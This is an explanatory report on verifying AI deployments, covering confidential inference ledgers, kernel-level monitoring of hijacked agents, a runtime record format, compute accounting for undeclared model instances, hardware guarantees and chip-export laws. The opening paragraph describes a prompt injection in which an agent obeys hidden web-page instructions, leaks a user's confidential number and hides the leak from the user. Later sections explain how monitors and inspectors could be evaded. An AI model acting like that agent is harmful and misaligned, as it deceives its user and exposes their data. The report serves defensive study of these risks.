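In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and later asked for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contained hidden instructions to send the number to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent followed these instructions and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the ledger contained the outgoing request, including the number, so the user could discover it.

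The CORDE team ran 723 benchmark tasks that made frequent calls to outside services, using a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without them, an increase of 0.44 percent. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which hardly matters in tasks this long but would matter more for an agent that made many quick calls. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched entries in the ledger. When the team deliberately made the ledger fail, the requests did not go out.

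CORDE relies on the serving program, vLLM, to keep each user's data separate and to communicate only within the service. The intruder at NEAR AI took over that kind of component. Code inside a compromised serving program might be able to send data out without declaring it.

The ledger also keeps a copy of everything the program discloses. The copies are encrypted, but a hospital that approved the service because it stores no records would have to make an exception for them.

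### Watching agents on a shared cluster

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built for AI agents on shared research computers, enforces limits on an agent's actions. Each agent gets a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A probe in the operating system's kernel monitors the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, software on the machine signs a report of these actions, and a central verifier compares the report with the profile.

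If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is. An agent can break a rule while its code and identity are exactly as approved. AEGIS is meant for agents that hidden instructions have hijacked, and a hijacked agent still has its owner's valid credentials.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. With reports every second, detection took about half a second because they launched each attack halfway between reports. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. Before detection, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is enough for a patient's name and diagnosis, so AEGIS can limit a theft but can't prevent the first violation. The reported delays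 don't include the time it takes to stop the job.

In a separate controlled study, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks without its optional list of known malicious instructions, and all four with it. Removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and AEGIS detected none when its profile covered only file paths. Each attack in the study therefore had a check that suited it, but a new kind of attack might not. AEGIS also will not treat an action as a violation if the profile allows it.

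AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were independent, the formula used for the model's tests gives an upper bound of about 7 percent on the false-alarm rate, so a busy cluster could still see many false alarms. The verifier used less than 0.06 percent of the processor's time in the main tests. In the controlled study, total overhead was about 1 percent with 10 agents and 4 percent with 500.

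The design assumes that whoever relies on AEGIS controls the cluster and that attackers cannot take over the operating system. These assumptions suit a university that wants to contain its own users' agents. A hospital that distrusts the company running its servers would need the probe and the verifier to run in TEEs that the hospital could attest.

### A common format for records

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence) is a format for runtime records. According to a press release from OPAQUE (2026), a TRACE record is signed and shows which software ran, which policies applied to it, what classes of data were involved and which tools an agent called. The format combines existing standards, including the RATS architecture for attestation and SPIFFE for naming programs, so that customers can compare records from different clouds and chip makers. AMD, Intel and Microsoft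 are among the founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation will govern the standard.

TRACE is a format that gives programs a standard way to report that they applied a policy. OPAQUE calls it a "hardware-enforced governance record", but a separate program has to apply the policy because a format cannot block an action.

| System | When it acts | What it can stop | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
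| CORDE | Before data leaves the TEE | Any disclosure that the ledger has not recorded | The exact data, the recipient and the reason |
| AEGIS | After it detects a violation | Further actions by the same agent | Use of files, network connections and tools |
| TRACE | While the workload runs | Nothing by itself | Software, policies, classes of data and tools |

The press release reports 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in ten weeks but no experiments. The reliability of a TRACE record depends on the program that wrote it. If that program runs outside the TEE, the operator may be able to make it record a policy that nobody applied. If it runs inside, the hospital can check the program's measurement, but an intruder could still exploit a flaw in the program to make it sign a false record.

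## Showing an outside inspector that no instance is missing

If the hospital's company ran forty undeclared servers, neither attestation nor output verification would reveal them. The hospital may not mind, as long as its records never reach those servers. But a regulator that limits how many copies of a model may run, or a state that has signed a treaty with a rival, needs to know that no such servers exist.

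*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into two checks. The inspector has to establish that the operator makes no undeclared use of its known data centres and that it has no unknown ones. A cheating operator will choose whichever violation is easier to hide, so the weaker check determines how well the whole system detects cheating.

### Counting chips and hours

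A completeness check starts with an inventory of chips, because somebody had to make, sell and ship each one. An inspector can have a random sample of the listed GPUs sign a fresh challenge to show that they exist. To find unlisted GPUs, the inspector needs supply-chain records. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the locations and owners of randomly sampled chips from the factory until their destruction. If the manufacturer delivered 10,400 GPUs to a company that lists 10,000, the company has to account for the other 400, which may be broken, resold or running elsewhere. Chips sold before the tracking began are harder to trace.

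The inspector also needs to know what the listed chips did. Each chip could sign a receipt for every workload, recording the model's digest and the start and end times. An operator could hide an undeclared model by not issuing receipts for it, so the chip has to issue them automatically and make gaps visible, for example by numbering them. Baker and colleagues think secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, might enforce this. Weights and data that the operator had disguised would still be difficult to identify.

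Compute accounting then compares the inventory with the receipts:

unexplained GPU-hours = GPUs in the inventory × hours in the period − GPU-hours on receipts.

### A gap of 12,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 GPUs, which supply 240,000 GPU-hours a day, and the receipts cover 228,000. The missing 12,000 GPU-hours could be 500 GPUs running all day, enough for 62 copies of a model that needs eight GPUs, or all 10,000 GPUs standing idle for 72 minutes each.

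| Possible explanation | What the inspector might find |
|---|---|
| Innocent: servers waited for requests | Low power use, mostly at quiet times |
| Innocent: servers restarted and loaded weights | Short gaps after each update |
| Innocent: GPUs failed or needed maintenance | Repair records for the same GPUs |
| Innocent: software lost some receipts | Missing numbers, but matching entries in request logs |
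| Suspicious: GPUs served an undeclared model | High power use and network traffic without receipts |
| Suspicious: GPUs trained or fine-tuned a model | Long, steady runs on the same group of GPUs |
| Suspicious: somebody moved GPUs to another site | Empty slots, or chips that do not answer a challenge |

The inspector can test some of these explanations with arithmetic. If every GPU took the 287 seconds that Yin and Wang needed to load a model with a standard loader, one restart of the whole fleet would account for only about 800 of the 12,000 hours.

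Power meters can help distinguish idle GPUs from busy ones. Suppose a busy GPU draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. The missing hours would use 8,400 kilowatt-hours if the GPUs were busy and 1,200 if they were idle, a difference of 7,200. The declared 228,000 GPU-hours would use 159,600 kilowatt-hours. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector would have to predict that consumption to within about 4.5 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that power use depends on the type of calculation, the memory traffic and the weather.

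The receipts may also exaggerate how long the declared work took. To guard against this, the inspector can estimate the hours from the amount of computation:

GPU-hours explained = operations in the declared work ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × share of the peak that is achievable).

The last term is hard to estimate because the share ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Suppose the inspector assumes that 40 percent is achievable, but the company secretly reaches 50 percent. It could finish the work in 182,400 GPU-hours, claim 228,000, and have 1,900 GPUs free all day for other work. If the inspector assumes 50 percent and an honest company reaches only 40 percent, the company will seem to be hiding 1,900 GPUs on top of the original 500.

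Baker and colleagues claim only that their methods could verify large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The 500 GPUs fall below that threshold. The hospital company's forty undeclared servers would too. At eight GPUs each, they would have 320 GPUs, or 0.8 percent of the company's total. Compute accounting good enough for a treaty on training the largest models could therefore miss dozens of undeclared instances.

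### Watching the network and visiting the site

An undeclared instance has to receive requests and return answers, so an inspector can also look for one by monitoring the network cables. Network taps copy a sample of the traffic between servers or chips, and the inspector checks it for anything the declared work does not explain. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues say manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them. The inspector also needs unencrypted traffic or the decryption key, but confidential computing encrypts much of that traffic.

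Inspectors on site can count the racks and look for power cables that bypass the meters. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities for hidden rooms during construction. To find an undeclared data centre, inspectors need a lead, such as an infrared satellite image or an unexplained chip delivery. A satellite may not help if the data centre is underground or looks like another kind of building.

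### Adding a guarantee processor to each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building much of the verification into the hardware. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip together with a guarantee processor, which could read everything that entered or left the chip. The processors could combine their records to sign a statement that a model's training took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

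The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. A government might require a licence for very large workloads, or several governments might have to approve any change to the rules. A chip that missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working.

None of this covers chips without a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect an international body would have to monitor the relevant chip factories and register all powerful AI chips. They also assume that every party can inspect the open-source design, confirm that the manufactured devices match it, and rely on the enclosure to withstand attacks by another state's laboratory. The last assumption is demanding, given how cheaply researchers carried out the TEE.fail attack.

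Petrie and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The technology could take years to develop, and early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. Some groups would stockpile ordinary chips, and a state with its own factories could leave the agreement by making more of them. The processor cannot determine whether someone searching for a software flaw means to repair it or exploit it. Governments could abuse a worldwide system for controlling chips, so they suggest requiring several states to approve each rule, or using the system only for verification.

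They also use a simple model to work out when states would keep such an agreement. In the model, the agreement is stable if inspectors detect cheating soon enough to hold the cheater's chance of winning the race to 75 percent or less, uncoordinated development has at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times as much as complying. A government that valued victory much more highly would still be tempted to cheat.

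### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues doubt that security features in AI chips are reliable enough to use alone. Chip makers often put speed ahead of security. They also can't repair most hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others.

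| Layer | How it might reveal undeclared use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Receipts that the operator cannot suppress | Hardware flaws and distrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Traffic that declared work does not explain | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Unexplained power use or computing time | Wide margins of error |
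| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Multiple layers are meant to force a cheating operator to defeat all of them, but they can fail together, as multiple roots of trust can. An operator that confines a project to a few trusted people weakens the last three layers at once, and all three technical layers need software and hardware that the inspector can trust.

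Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they work better against large projects than small ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 50 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 64 percent. With five people, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Running a few extra copies of a finished model might need only five people, and AI agents that take over engineering work could reduce the number further.

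### Rival states without shared chips

The United States and China may never agree on a processor to trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any circuits for the other side to find. Some researchers argue that the two states don't need shared chips, because each can use its own and check the other's results.

In one such design, passive splitters copy the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables. The operator and the inspector can both examine the splitters, which contain no software. Simple devices hash the copied traffic, and the inspector receives only the hashes while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers on the site. Machines from each side recompute the declared work and compare their results. Only a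 short answer in an agreed format leaves the sealed computers, so the inspector doesn't see the weights or the users' data.

This approach relies on deterrence, because a state that cheats has to avoid detection every time. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating.

If a violation were worth $10 million and getting caught cost $1 billion, any chance of detection above 1 percent would be enough to deter it. The parts are also simpler than a guarantee processor, and engineers could add them to existing data centres.

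The design assumes that the monitored machines have no other connection to the outside, and that guards, cameras and surprise inspections prevent anyone from swapping the equipment. Because honest errors can also produce mismatched hashes, the two states would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Treating every mismatch as a violation would cause false alarms that could destroy the agreement, while letting the operator blame every mismatch on a fault would make cheating easier.

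The most serious objection is that network taps provide no information about a data centre the inspector does not know about. Supporters of the design accept this and treat chip tracking as a separate, mostly political problem. The design therefore addresses only undeclared use of known data centres, and the states would still need a shared method for tracing chips.

### How close attested inference is to general use

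In September 2026, Ansari rated attested inference "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion. The rating relies on documents from four large providers, dated 22 May 2026. Google and Amazon offered protected hardware but did not offer attested inference through their main model services. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference.

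Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI introduced its private inference service on 29 September and announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. OpenAI describes the protected hardware as "attested confidential environments". According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), OpenAI has not set a date for a wider release.

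*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a report on confidential inference. There was no sign of a public service based on the report by early December. Google's planned software checks for Private AI Compute apply to consumers' devices, whereas Ansari's rating covers the interfaces that developers use.

Ansari's standard for "currently deployable" requires production use at a major provider, so a closed pilot does not meet it. The rating is still reasonable for the four companies' developer services, but it understates how ready the technology is, because Apple and Cohere already run attested inference for their users.

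The tools needed for a completeness check are further from being ready. Ansari estimates that hardware-signed certificates for individual outputs, which could serve as receipts, need roughly five to ten years of research. Ansari gives monitoring of the power used for inference the lowest rating, "speculative", because no provider offers it as a governance tool.

### What the law requires

No law in force by December 2026 appears to require operators to attest their deployed models or chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari compares this threshold with those in a US executive order, since revoked, and a voluntary UK code, and finds that none creates a duty for inference. The comparison does not cover export controls or US state laws, so a narrower requirement could exist elsewhere.

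The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism that helps show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because a company that knows the date can move its chips beforehand.

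Accounts of the bill differ on whether it requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a congressional press release that describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to install tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepts some existing security practices. The text that Rehman quotes supports ZDNet Korea's account, since audits alone could be enough.

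*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists "company attestations" among the options. These seem to be declarations by a company, not evidence signed by a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

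Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would help inspectors keep an inventory of exported chips, but the committee's requirement concerns where the chips are, not which models they run.

A second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines, and a credible report would have to trigger an investigation within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill and sent it to the House.
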